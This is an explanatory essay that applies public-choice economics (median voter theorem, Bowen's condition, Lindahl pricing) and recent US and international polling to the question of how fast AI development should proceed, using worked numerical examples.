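# Majority Preference and Total Willingness to Pay on the Pace of AI Development

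## Two ways to choose a pace for AI: majority vote and total value

The pace of AI development is how fast companies build and release more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, compared with today. People disagree about whether it should slow down. A society can settle the question by majority vote, which gives each voter equal weight. It can also add up what each option is worth to everyone affected and choose the one with the larger total, which is how economists usually weigh the costs and benefits of a policy. The two methods sometimes lead to different choices.

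A hypothetical group of 100 people is choosing between a slower pace of AI development and the present one. Sixty-four would each pay $100 for the slower pace, 28 would each pay $50 to keep the present pace, and the remaining 8 would each pay $1,000 to keep it.

| Group | People | Each would pay | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 64 | $100 | $6,400 |
| Keep the pace, mild preference | 28 | $50 | $1,400 |
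| Keep the pace, strong preference | 8 | $1,000 | $8,000 |

Slowing down wins the vote by 64 to 36. But the 36 would pay a total of $9,400 to keep the current pace, more than the $6,400 the 64 would pay to slow down. The eight people with strong preferences would alone pay more than the 64 combined.

The dollar values are invented. The head counts resemble the results of a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow. That 8% differs from the eight people in the example, who only want to keep the present pace, and a question about speed does not measure what anyone would pay.

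### Putting preferences into dollars

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get an outcome. Someone whose willingness to pay for a slowdown is $100 would accept one that cost them $99 in higher prices or taxes, but not one that cost $101. The measure puts people who want opposite things on one scale and captures the intensity of their preferences, whereas a yes-or-no ballot records only which outcome they prefer. One defect of measuring in dollars is that a rich person can offer $1,000 more easily than a poor one can.

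The two methods can be compared using each person's valuation, which is the amount they would pay to keep the present pace rather than slow down. For someone who would pay to slow down, the valuation is the amount they would pay, with a minus sign. Of the hundred people, 64 have a valuation of −$100, 28 have +$50 and 8 have +$1,000.

The median valuation is the one in the middle when all hundred stand in order from lowest to highest. The 50th and 51st people both belong to the group of 64, so the median is −$100. With two options on the ballot, the sign of the median gives the winner: if it is negative, at least half of the people want to slow down. The mean valuation is the sum of all valuations divided by the number of people:

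$$\frac{64 \times (-100) + 28 \times 50 + 8 \times 1000}{100} = \frac{3000}{100} = +30$$

The mean is the total divided by a hundred, so a positive mean implies that total willingness to pay is larger for keeping the pace. The vote and the total disagree whenever the median and the mean have opposite signs, as they do here, where the median is −$100 and the mean is +$30.

The cause is skew, a lopsided distribution in which a few extreme valuations pull the mean away from the median. Skew does not always reverse the result. If the eight valued the present pace at $500 each instead of $1,000, its supporters would offer $5,400 in all ($4,000 plus $1,400) against the same $6,400. The mean would be −$10, and both methods would favour slowing down. The total favours keeping the present pace only if the eight value it at more than $625 each, the point at which their $5,000 plus the other $1,400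 equals $6,400.

The vote stays at 64 to 36 throughout, and would even if the eight valued the present pace at a million dollars each, which would raise the mean to $79,950. Defenders of majority rule can count this as a virtue, because the total depends heavily on a few large valuations, which are hard to check and which people have strong reason to exaggerate once they know their answers will decide the matter. But a majority vote gives the same result whether eight people stand to lose $500 or a million dollars each, and most people would want a decision-maker to know which it is. Bowen (1943), in *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources*, worked out when the two methods agree. The main requirement is that the median and mean valuations are equal.

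### Majority voting over many possible paces

A vote between two options produces a winner unless it ties. *Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that a unique majority and minority are guaranteed only on a single issue with exactly two options, as in a typical referendum. The pace of AI development could be anything from a complete halt, through various degrees of slowing, to a speed well above today's, and it is not obvious that any one pace would beat all the others.

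In 1948, Duncan Black found a condition under which at least one option cannot be beaten by any other in a majority vote. Voters must have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one favourite level and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Black expected such preferences in some important practical problems. The lecture slides *Duncan Black* (Vlek, 2009) give the example of the legal school-leaving age, where a voter who thinks 16 is the right age will normally like 17 less and 18 even less.

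The median voter's preferred pace has as many voters wanting to go faster as wanting to go slower. Black proved that if everyone has single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote. *The Median Voter Model* (Congleton 2002) illustrates this with three friends picking a restaurant. Al wants to spend $5 on lunch, Bob $10 and Charlie $20, and each prefers prices nearer to his own favourite. Bob is the median voter, and his $10 restaurant beats the $20 one with Al's vote and the $5 one with Charlie's.

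The proof works the same way for any number of voters. The median voter and everyone with a higher favourite prefer the median voter's favourite to any lower option, and together they make up more than half of an odd-numbered electorate. By the same reasoning, a majority prefers it to any higher option. With an even number of voters, two people are in the middle, and their favourites may tie if they differ. Vlek notes that a chair then has to decide. Black also had groups larger than small committees in mind. A passage of his paper, reproduced in the forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*, allows the members to be scattered over the country like the electors of a parliamentary constituency.

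Suppose the hundred people have a third option. Of the 64 who want to slow down, 20 would like a complete halt to new systems and 44 would like to halve the pace. The remaining 36 still prefer the present pace. If the people are lined up from the slowest preferred pace to the fastest, the 50th and 51st both want half pace. If preferences are single-peaked, half pace beats a halt by 80 to 20 and the present pace by 64 to 36, however strongly anyone feels. Vlek lists among the theorem's consequences that the shape of a voter's preference curve does not matter so long as it has a single peak.

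Black's result needs more than single peaks. Aldrich (2023), a political scientist, adds two conditions: anyone can propose any alternative at any time, and every vote is between two alternatives. Real ballots often don't meet the first condition. Suppose an official offers the hundred people only a halt or the present pace. If the 44 who want half pace prefer the present pace to a halt, the present pace wins by 80 to 20, even though 64 of the hundred want AI to slow down.

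Single-peakedness can also fail. Some people who like the present pace might think half pace the worst choice, because it gives up much of the benefit without removing the danger, while a halt would at least remove the danger. If all 36 thought this way, a halt would beat half pace by 56 to 44, half pace would beat the present pace by 64 to 36, and the present pace would beat a halt by 80 to 20, so every option would lose to another. Congleton gives a three-voter case with the same circular pattern. When the winner of each vote faces the next option, the last option to enter wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the outcome.

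A second dimension causes a similar problem. Voters might care about both the pace and who controls the most capable systems, and they might trade one off against the other. Aldrich describes the conditions for a stable majority choice in two dimensions as extremely restrictive. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, proved a weaker result, that under certain conditions the mean voter's favourite option is unbeatable if a challenger needs a majority of 64%. (The mean is taken over voters' tastes, not dollars, and the 64% is unrelated to the 64 people in the example.) A single dimension may work better in practice than the theory suggests. Congleton cites a 1985 study by Keith Poole and Steven Daniels, who found that one dimension could explain 80 to 90% of recorded votes in the US Congress. That study covers legislators before AI was on the agenda, so it only modestly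 supports treating the pace of AI as a single dimension.

Even where the theorem holds, the median voter's favourite may not be the option with the greatest total value. Congleton explains that votes decide the outcome regardless of how strongly people feel or how much they would pay, so the winning policy can leave potential gains unrealized. In the example, the 36 could pay each of the 64 $100 in exchange for the present pace and still be $3,000 better off in total. The 64 might not accept $100, though, because the least money a person would accept to put up with an outcome can exceed the most they would pay to avoid it.

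### Who sets the pace now

The hundred people have to settle on one pace because they all live with the same one. Economists treat a risk or benefit that everyone shares as a public good for two reasons. One person's enjoyment of it subtracts nothing from anyone else's, which is Paul Samuelson's definition as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, and nobody can exclude those who do not pay. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the paying to others, and Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little AI safety as a result.

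Neither majority vote nor total value currently decides the pace of AI development. Companies choose which systems to build and when to release them, with money from investors, and governments choose whether to set limits. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, cancelled the October 2026 release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Major AI companies signed an accord with the White House shortly afterwards, but it is voluntary. Lawmakers from both parties have proposed regulation, but Pointer judged that none of it was likely to advance soon because Congress was in recess before the midterm elections. President Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Internationally, according to Blomquist and colleagues, the leading developers and a few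 states hold disproportionate power over AI safety.

The market reflects part of the total, because those among the 36 who want the products of faster development can buy them, and their money reaches the companies. The 64 have no product to buy that would slow AI down. If they tried to pool their $6,400 to slow it, each would gain by letting the other 63 contribute. Today's pace is therefore a poor guide to which side has the larger total.

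Still, people do vote on matters that affect the pace. They elect legislators, who can require safety tests before a release or cap the computing power used to build a system. Congleton explains that two candidates competing for votes move towards the median voter because the candidate closer to that voter is also closer to more than half of the electorate, and wins. The public has less direct influence on treaties. In the United States, a treaty in which governments agreed to slow down together would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 64% support in the chamber would fall just short. Local permits come nearest to a direct vote. The data centers that run AI need land, electricity and permission to build. Local officials often decide whether to grant that permission, and residents can vote them out. The Los Angeles Times reported that data centers had become a prominent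 issue in major races ahead of the 2026 midterms.

Adding up dollars also has an official role in the United States, where executive agencies have to estimate the costs and benefits of their largest regulations, in money where they can. Congress could pass a law to slow AI because 64 of every 100 people want it, and the agency writing the detailed rules could then calculate that the costs to those 100 people exceed the benefits by $3,000.

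## Bowen's condition: when a majority picks the efficient level

The American economist Howard Bowen asked when a majority of voters would choose the efficient amount of a public good if any amount could be provided. The efficient amount is the one with the largest total value after subtracting its cost.

Suppose five people must decide how many weeks of safety testing to require before each new AI system is released. The tests protect all five at once, which makes testing a public good. Each week of testing costs $100, which they split equally at $20 each.

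A person's marginal valuation is the most they would pay for one more week, given the number already planned. It falls as the weeks add up, since early tests usually catch more faults than later ones. Each person wants to keep adding weeks while the next one is worth more than $20 to them. In general, if $N$ people share a marginal cost $MC$ equally, person $i$ wants the amount $G_i$ at which their marginal valuation $v_i$ equals their share:

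$$v_i(G_i) = \frac{MC}{N}$$

Because marginal valuations fall, each person has a single favourite amount, and by Black's theorem the median favourite wins. Call it $G_m$. The median voter's marginal valuation at $G_m$ is exactly $MC/N$. Everyone who wanted more values another unit at more than that, and everyone who wanted less values it at less. The middle valuation is therefore $MC/N$:

$$\text{median of } v_i(G_m) = \frac{MC}{N}$$

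Efficiency depends on the sum. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, a lecture on public finance, explains how Bowen found it. For a private good such as bread, economists add up the quantities that people want at each price, because a loaf feeds only the person who eats it. One week of testing serves everybody, so Bowen added up what people would pay at each quantity. Another unit is worth providing as long as that sum exceeds its cost, and the efficient amount $G^*$ is where the two are equal. Dividing both sides by $N$ gives the mean:

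$$\sum_i v_i(G^*) = MC \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{mean of } v_i(G^*) = \frac{MC}{N}$$

The majority's amount is efficient if the mean marginal valuation at $G_m$ equals the median, which is $MC/N$. The majority provides too little if the mean is higher than the median and too much if it is lower.

Under a formula from the course notes *Examples of public goods decision processes, given logarithmic valuation* (2011), each person's marginal valuation is a personal constant divided by the number of weeks. Someone with a constant of $200 would pay $20 for one more week when ten are already planned, and $10 when twenty are.

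| Person | Constant | Favourite number of weeks | Value of one more week after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $10 |
| B | $150 | 7.5 | $15 |
| C | $200 | 10 | $20 |
| D | $250 | 12.5 | $25 |
| E | $800 | 40 | $80 |

C is the median voter, and the five choose ten weeks. One more week would then be worth $150 to the group and cost $100. The efficient number is 15, the sum of the constants ($1,500) divided by the cost of a week. The five extra weeks would cost $500 and be worth about $608. Voting still does better than leaving each person to buy tests alone, because E would pay for only eight weeks, stopping when another was worth just $100 to E, and the others would pay for none.

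If E's constant were $300, the constants would be evenly spaced around C's and would sum to $1,000, so the efficient number of weeks would be ten, the same as the majority's choice. A symmetric distribution always gives this result because its mean and median are equal, but an asymmetric one can too. For example, constants of $50, $190, $200, $230 and $330 have a median and a mean of $200, so the majority again chooses the efficient ten weeks.

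### Unequal incomes and the taxes that correct for them

Bergstrom (1979), in *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?*, turned Bowen's argument into a formal theorem and generalised it. He also identified skewed incomes as a common reason why majority voting is not efficient, even if everyone has the same tastes and pays the same tax.

Richer people will usually pay more for the same thing, so a majority can choose less than the efficient amount even when everyone has the same tastes. Suppose three people have incomes of $20,000, $40,000 and $120,000, and identical Cobb-Douglas tastes under which each wants to spend 5% of their income on a public good. If everyone must pay the same amount, they prefer payments of $1,000, $2,000 and $6,000 per person, respectively. The majority picks the median voter's choice of $2,000 per person, or $6,000 in total. The efficient total is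 5% of their combined income of $180,000, which is $9,000. The majority provides two-thirds of the efficient amount because the median income of $40,000 is two-thirds of the mean of $60,000.

In his 2002 lecture, Bergstrom showed that with these tastes the efficient amount depends on total income, not on who has it. If the richest person gave $20,000 to the middle one, the efficient total would still be $9,000, but the median income would rise to $60,000 and the three would vote for the efficient amount. *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) cited studies showing that the mean of actual incomes is above the median, as it is in the example.

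One solution is a scheme, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, that makes each person's share of the cost proportional to their marginal valuation. Of the five people deciding on tests, C would pay 13% of the cost and E 53%, and all five would want 15 weeks of testing. But someone has to know the valuations, and if an official asks for them and sets the shares accordingly, people have a reason to understate them. The course notes work out what happens when everyone answers in their own interest. In the example, A, B, C and D would report that testing is worth nothing to them, and the group would be back at the eight weeks that E would buy alone.

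Bergstrom's alternative, which he named a pseudo-Lindahl equilibrium, needs much less information because the government does not have to discover what each person privately thinks a public good is worth. *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?* combines majority voting with tax rates that depend on income and other observable characteristics. For the three people with different incomes, a tax in proportion to income is enough. Each wants to pay 5% of their income, and a total of $9,000 costs each of them 5%, so the vote is unanimous.

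People with the same income still differ in their tastes. If those differences balance out, so that the person in the middle has a valuation equal to their tax share, the majority still picks the efficient amount. Bergstrom claimed this only for a certain class of societies. *Pseudo Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2025) uses the same name for a solution to any choice among a finite set of alternatives, derived from an imaginary market.

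The tax system also determines whether the majority provides too little or too much. In 1970 Robin Barlow proposed a rule for when majorities provide too little, based on how quickly demand and tax rates rise with income. Bergstrom (1973), in *A Note on Efficient Taxation*, found that the rule is not true in general but holds under some fairly plausible extra assumptions. It works for the three incomes. With equal payments, which do not rise with income, the majority provides too little. If the tax shares were instead 5%, 15% and 80%, the middle voter would pay only 15 cents of each dollar spent and would want a total of $13,333, which would win and is well above the efficient $9,000.

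### Voting on a range of speeds

The same reasoning applies when the hundred people choose a speed for AI. The present pace is 1, so 0.5 is half as fast and 3 is three times as fast. Sixty-four people want 0.5, 28 want 1 and 8 want 3, though in the earlier example those eight only wanted to keep the present pace. A speed other than their favourite costs each person $100 times the square of the difference between the two, so someone who wants 1 loses $25 at 0.5 and $400 at 3.

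The median voter wants a speed of 0.5, but total loss is smallest at the mean of the favourite speeds, 0.84. With squared losses, a small increase in speed helps each person who wants to go faster, and hurts each person who wants to go slower, in proportion to how far they are from their favourite, so the gains and losses balance at the mean.

| Speed | Loss to the 64 | Loss to the 28 | Loss to the 8 | Total |
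|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (majority's choice) | $0 | $700 | $5,000 | $5,700 |
| 0.84 (mean) | $740 | $72 | $3,732 | $4,544 |
| 1 (present pace) | $1,600 | $0 | $3,200 | $4,800 |

Bowen's condition leads to the same conclusion. At 0.5, the 64 place no value on a slightly higher speed, while the other 36 would all pay something for it. The median marginal valuation is therefore zero and the mean is positive, so the majority's choice is too slow. The present pace also has a smaller total loss than 0.5, though 0.5 would beat it by 64 votes to 36.

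These totals assume that everyone minds equally about a given distance from their favourite. If some people care more, their losses count for more, and the best speed $s^*$ is an average in which each person's favourite $b_i$ has a weight $w_i$ for intensity:

$$s^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the 8 care five times as much as everyone else, they count as 40 people and the best speed is 1.36. If the 64 care five times as much, they count as 320 and the best speed is 0.60. The vote produces 0.5 in both cases. A person could not tell from a poll that recorded only favourite speeds whether the best policy was to speed up by 36% or slow down by 40%.

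In this example the majority can never choose a speed that is too fast, because nobody wants a speed below 0.5. That changes if 20 of the 64 want a complete halt, a speed of 0, and only 44 want 0.5. The median is still 0.5. With equal weights the mean is 0.74, so the majority's choice is again too slow. But if the 20 care five times as much as everyone else, the efficient speed falls to 0.41, so the majority's choice is too fast. If they care 3.4 times as much, 0.5 is exactly efficient. A few people with intense preferences can pull the efficient speed to either side of the majority's choice. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe may care as intensely as people who expect it to make them rich.

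The result also depends on how quickly losses grow. If each person lost $100 times the distance instead of its square, the median would minimise the total loss, and the majority's 0.5 would be the best speed with equal weights. The total loss would be $3,400 at that speed, against $4,352 at 0.84. This case is closer to the view that tripling the pace is only a few times as bad as raising it by half. If tripling it could be hundreds of times worse, losses would grow even faster than the square of the distance.

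Asking everyone for their favourite speed and averaging the answers wouldn't reliably give the true mean, because people would exaggerate. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2018), in *The Dimensions of Consensus*, credit Francis Galton with noticing this in 1907 and recommending the median because exaggeration doesn't move it. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, found that when the average decides, almost everyone names one of the two extremes.

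Suppose the hundred may name any speed from 0 to 3. The 64 who want 0.5 will name 0, and the 8 will name 3. The 28 who want 1 can get that speed by naming about 2.7, which brings the average vote to 1, faster than the true mean of 0.84. Renault and Trannoy still see a use for averaging votes, because it lets a minority shift the result, whereas under majority voting the smaller of two opposed camps can have no influence.

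### Does the condition hold for AI?

The assumption that everyone pays the same share looks least realistic for AI. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, gives the general rule for unequal shares. If taxes do not discourage work, a self-interested person backs more spending when their own marginal valuation exceeds their own share of the cost. If taxes do discourage work, the person first has to reduce that valuation, because the tax raises less. The vote then depends on the median of people's net gains (valuation minus personal cost), while efficiency depends on the mean.

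For example, suppose delaying every new AI system by a month would make each of the hundred people safer, and each values the added safety at $20, for a total of $2,000. The delay would cost the group $8,920 in lost benefits. If they shared the cost equally, each would lose $89.20 and all hundred would vote against the delay, which is the efficient decision. But suppose 8 of them own shares in AI companies and would lose $1,000 each, while the other 92 would lose $10 each. The total cost is still $8,920, but the delay now wins 92 to 8.

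The opposite can happen too. If a faster release schedule gave 92 people a slightly better chatbot and eliminated 8 people's jobs, a majority could vote for it even though the total loss was larger than the total gain. When shares are unequal, voting tends to err in the direction that puts the losses on a small group. For the pace of AI, that could mean too much caution if the small group is mostly people who profit from AI, or too little if it is mostly people whom AI harms.

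Another difference is that Bowen's voters know what they will pay, whereas the main cost of a faster pace is a risk of unknown size. Suppose two people would each pay $100 for every percentage point taken off the chance of a disaster. One thinks a slowdown would remove one point and the other thinks five, so their valuations are $100 and $500. They care equally about disasters but disagree about the facts. The mean and median valuations therefore depend partly on guesses about the risk. If most people misjudge it in the same direction, the mean and median could coincide and the majority's choice would still be wrong. Bowen's condition can show only that a vote is efficient given what voters believe.

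Bergstrom's point about identical tastes suggests that richer people would pay more to be safer, which would raise the total value of a slowdown. But richer people are also more likely to own shares in AI companies, which would raise the total value of speed, so the net effect on mean willingness to pay isn't obvious.

A government can shift a tax bill from one person to another, but it can't give someone a smaller share of a disaster that would affect everybody. It could, however, attach payments to the speed of development. In the example with squared losses, the government could start from a speed of 0.5 and, for each increase of 0.01, collect $4.32 from each of the 8 and $0.32 from each of the 28, and pay $0.68 to each of the 64. The payments balance, and all hundred people would then want a speed of 0.84.

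These are Lindahl prices, and setting them requires knowing how much each person values the pace. The pseudo-Lindahl version would base them on things a tax office can observe, such as shareholdings or occupation, and would work only if these predicted people's valuations well enough. Economists have a lot of evidence on how preferences for spending on local public services vary with income. For the pace of AI, someone would first have to measure how valuations differ between, for example, software engineers and retired teachers.

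If the conditions fail, the size of the error depends on the spread of people's preferences. With squared losses and equal weights, the extra loss per person from using the median is proportional to the square of its distance from the mean. In the speed example the distance is 0.34, so the extra loss is $11.56 per person, or $1,156 for the hundred people, which is the difference between the first two totals in the table. The median of any distribution is at most one standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the mean) away from the mean. Gershkov and colleagues used this fact to show that majority voting achieves at least 50% of the best possible welfare, whatever the distribution of favourites, meaning that the total loss is at most twice the minimum. For the hundred people, the total loss is $5,700, about 1.25 times the minimum of $4,544.

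The bound of two assumes that everyone cares equally, so it no longer applies when how much people care varies with the speed they favour. If the 8 cared five times as much, their loss at 0.5 would be $25,000 instead of $5,000, and the total loss would be $25,700, compared with about $15,900 at the best speed of 1.36. Higher weights could push the ratio of these totals well above two.

Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, derived a similar result for a choice between two options. The majority is sure to pick the option with the higher total if the mean valuation is more than one standard deviation from zero. The hundred people's original choice between slowing down and keeping the present pace does not meet this condition, since the mean was $30 and the standard deviation about $294. Pivato also argued that, under certain conditions, the majority in a large population is very likely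 to pick the option with the highest total. In an illustration with 10,000 voters and seven options, he put the chance of this at 97.5% or more.

Bowen's result assumes that voters' valuations are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the distribution's mean and median have the same sign. A normal distribution, or bell curve, meets the second requirement as long as its mean is not zero. Valuations of the pace of AI could easily fail it if a small number of people have most of the money at stake. In that case, a larger population makes it more certain that the majority vote and total willingness to pay will disagree.

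Changing what people vote on can also reduce the error. Gershkov and colleagues studied votes on two issues at once, again with squared losses. Their example is the US Congress, which in 1974 stopped adding up separate spending decisions and began voting on the total budget before dividing it between programmes. They found that voting on the total and then the division often brings the result closer to the mean than voting on each issue separately. If voters' favourites on the two issues are independent and follow the same distribution, and it is of a common single-peaked type, the method achieves at least 88% of the best possible welfare.

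Lawmakers could apply this to AI by voting first on an overall limit on computing power, and then on how to split it between training new systems and running existing ones. The gain would depend on whether people's views on the two uses are independent. They may not be, since someone who distrusts AI companies may want less of both.

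## Deciding which choice about pace people are asked to value

Bowen's condition compares the median and mean valuations of one particular choice, so applying it to AI starts with specifying that choice. "Slow AI down" could mean mandatory safety standards, a one-year delay to new releases, a cap on computing power, a pause on systems that outperform humans, or a ban on data centers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes soft measures, which slow development without direct enforcement, from strong ones such as immediate bans. The same person can want a soft measure and pay to avoid a strong one, so each policy has its own median and mean.

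Suppose the hundred people consider three policies, including the slowdown from the first example. The figures are each person's valuation, so a negative figure means that the person wants the policy.

| Policy | 20 people | 44 people | 28 people | 8 people | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | −$80 | −$80 | −$10 | +$300 | −$80 | −$30 |
| Slowdown | −$100 | −$100 | +$50 | +$1,000 | −$100 | +$30 |
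| Ban on more powerful systems | −$300 | +$50 | +$100 | +$1,500 | +$50 | +$110 |

Safety standards win the vote by 92 to 8, and total willingness to pay is also higher for them than against them. The ban loses by 80 to 20, and total willingness to pay is also higher against it than for it. The vote and the total give different results only for the slowdown.

To value a one-year delay, an analyst has to decide what would happen without it, whether China would delay too, whose valuations to add up, and whether to ask people how much they would pay for the delay or how much money they would accept to go without it.

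### What happens without the policy

The baseline is the situation that people compare a policy with. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of policies. It recruited them from online opt-in panels and gives a margin of error of 4.2 points. These are the results in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026):

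| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards | Temporary ban | 66% | 21% |
| Temporary ban | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Local data centers with guardrails | No local data centers | 47% | 38% |
| No local data centers | Local data centers with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |

The temporary ban would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. It had 63% support when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. Support for an identically worded ban on local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed in the same way. About two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centers in the United States, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data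 centers*, but that figure alone can't show how many would still object if the centers came with safety rules.

The wording of the options also matters. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes "no regulation" as an approach that puts all responsibility for illegal activity on users. That is probably more permissive than the present arrangement, since the same document notes that government experts already test some companies' models before release. The 63% who preferred a ban may therefore have been rejecting something worse than the status quo. The institute says that most of its questions paired each option with its strongest objection, but the three on standards, bans and no regulation mention no drawback of regulating, such as slower progress or higher prices. Support for federal oversight was lowest, at 59%, on a question that warned respondents that safety tests could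 slow American AI development. The choice of baseline matters because the institute's report presents the results as a mandate for binding rules.

The Future of Life Institute, which works to steer AI away from extreme risks, also has a stake in the answers. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for it between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The resulting report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. The pause resembles the ban that only 21% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents chose over mandatory standards. The samples and definitions differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the format, because the 2025 respondents could support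 more than one policy. Support for slow development and support for the pause add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both.

People can even support opposing approaches. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among workers in AI and machine learning, yet 52% of them also supported unrestricted development.

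A question with one answer per person is more useful for finding the median. Of the adults surveyed, 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and about 34% wanted to wait until it is proven safe and controllable. The median answer is therefore to wait for proof. That could take one year or a hundred, depending on what counts as proof, so the median answer does not correspond to any particular pace. Respondents had also just read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks, which may have made waiting more attractive.

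Even "the present pace" is ambiguous because AI development may be accelerating. The AI Policy Institute cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. If the doubling time fell to four months, the tasks would become 128 times as long in 28 months, instead of 16 times. A law that held companies to a doubling every seven months would then slow them down, though it would have changed nothing a few years earlier. Respondents to the AP-NORC question reported by the Los Angeles Times, on whether AI is developing too fast, have to pick their own baseline.

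### Whether China slows down too

A slowdown that China joins is a different policy from one the United States undertakes alone. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI down and very few want to stop it completely, but most also think the United States must develop it faster than China does. These wishes are compatible if China also slows down or if the United States has a large enough lead, but many Americans doubt that it has one. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, and a third were not sure.

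Suppose that 44 of the 64 people who want a slowdown would pay $100 for one that China joins, but would pay $30 to avoid one that their own country undertakes alone. The other 20 want a slowdown in either case. The joint slowdown wins by 64 to 36 and the lone one loses by 80 to 20. If a ballot does not specify which, the 44 have to guess. Where $q$ is the probability that China joins, the slowdown is worth this much to each of them on average:

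$$100q - 30(1-q)$$

The result is positive if $q$ is above 23%. One piece of news about Chinese policy could therefore change the median voter's choice, even if no one's feelings about AI changed.

Some pollsters have made people choose between caution and the race with China. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority of voters would rather have stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. These results suggest that the median voter would give up some of the lead for safety, but they don't show how much, because "might lose" could mean a 5% chance or a 90% chance.

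People can value a US lead in AI without valuing it above safety. Pew found that 43% of Americans consider it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, while 22% consider it not too important or not at all important. The share who consider it extremely or very important is 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, so the two parties could place similar values on a joint slowdown but very different values on a slowdown by the United States alone.

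A joint slowdown should be worth more to most people than a slowdown by one country alone, yet only 55% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents supported working with other countries on shared safety standards, and 26% opposed it. The question included the objection that adversaries like China would continue without restrictions, so some respondents probably imagined an agreement that China had not signed.

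### Whose valuations count

A national vote counts only citizens, but a disaster caused by AI could kill people in any country. In the first example, the hundred people's total favours the present pace by $3,000. If 200 people abroad face the same danger and would each pay $20 to slow AI down, adding their $4,000 reverses the result. People abroad could also gain from faster development, for example through cheap medical advice where doctors are scarce, and counting those gains would strengthen the case for speed.

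For the preprint *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025 to compare preferences across Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether their purpose was people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

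Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. The two proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of the pairs, which implies that respondents chose the safety proposal roughly 61% of the time when the purposes differed. But the experiment did not ask about pace, and safety regulation need not slow AI down, so the 61% doesn't measure support for a slowdown.

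The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was modest in India and too small to be statistically significant in China (p = 0.072). India and China have the largest populations, so a world total counting each person equally might show less demand for caution than an American poll does. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. If richer people lean less towards caution, a total in dollars would give that view more weight than a count of people would.

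Future people cannot vote or pay. Economists usually include them by estimating their gains and losses and then discounting, which means reducing each amount for every year until it arrives. Suppose a slowdown today would be worth $100 to each of a hundred people who will be alive in 50 years, or $10,000 in total. At a discount rate of 2% a year, that is worth about $3,715 now, which outweighs the $3,000 in favour of the present pace. At 3% it is worth about $2,281, which does not. The result therefore depends on the analyst's choice of discount rate, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether to discount future people's welfare at all. Future people might also prefer the faster pace, if it brought them cures sooner.

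### Who holds the right to decide

Each valuation so far has been a willingness to pay. That fits a world in which companies have the right to release new systems and everyone else has to pay them to slow down. If the public had a right to the slower pace, companies would need its consent to keep the present one. The relevant amount would then be each person's willingness to accept, the least money they would take to consent.

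The two should be close for small amounts of money or ordinary goods, though in laboratory experiments people often demand more to give up a coffee mug than they would pay to buy one. For risks to health or life, the two can be far apart, because people can't pay more than they have but can demand any amount, and because money is a poor substitute for being alive.

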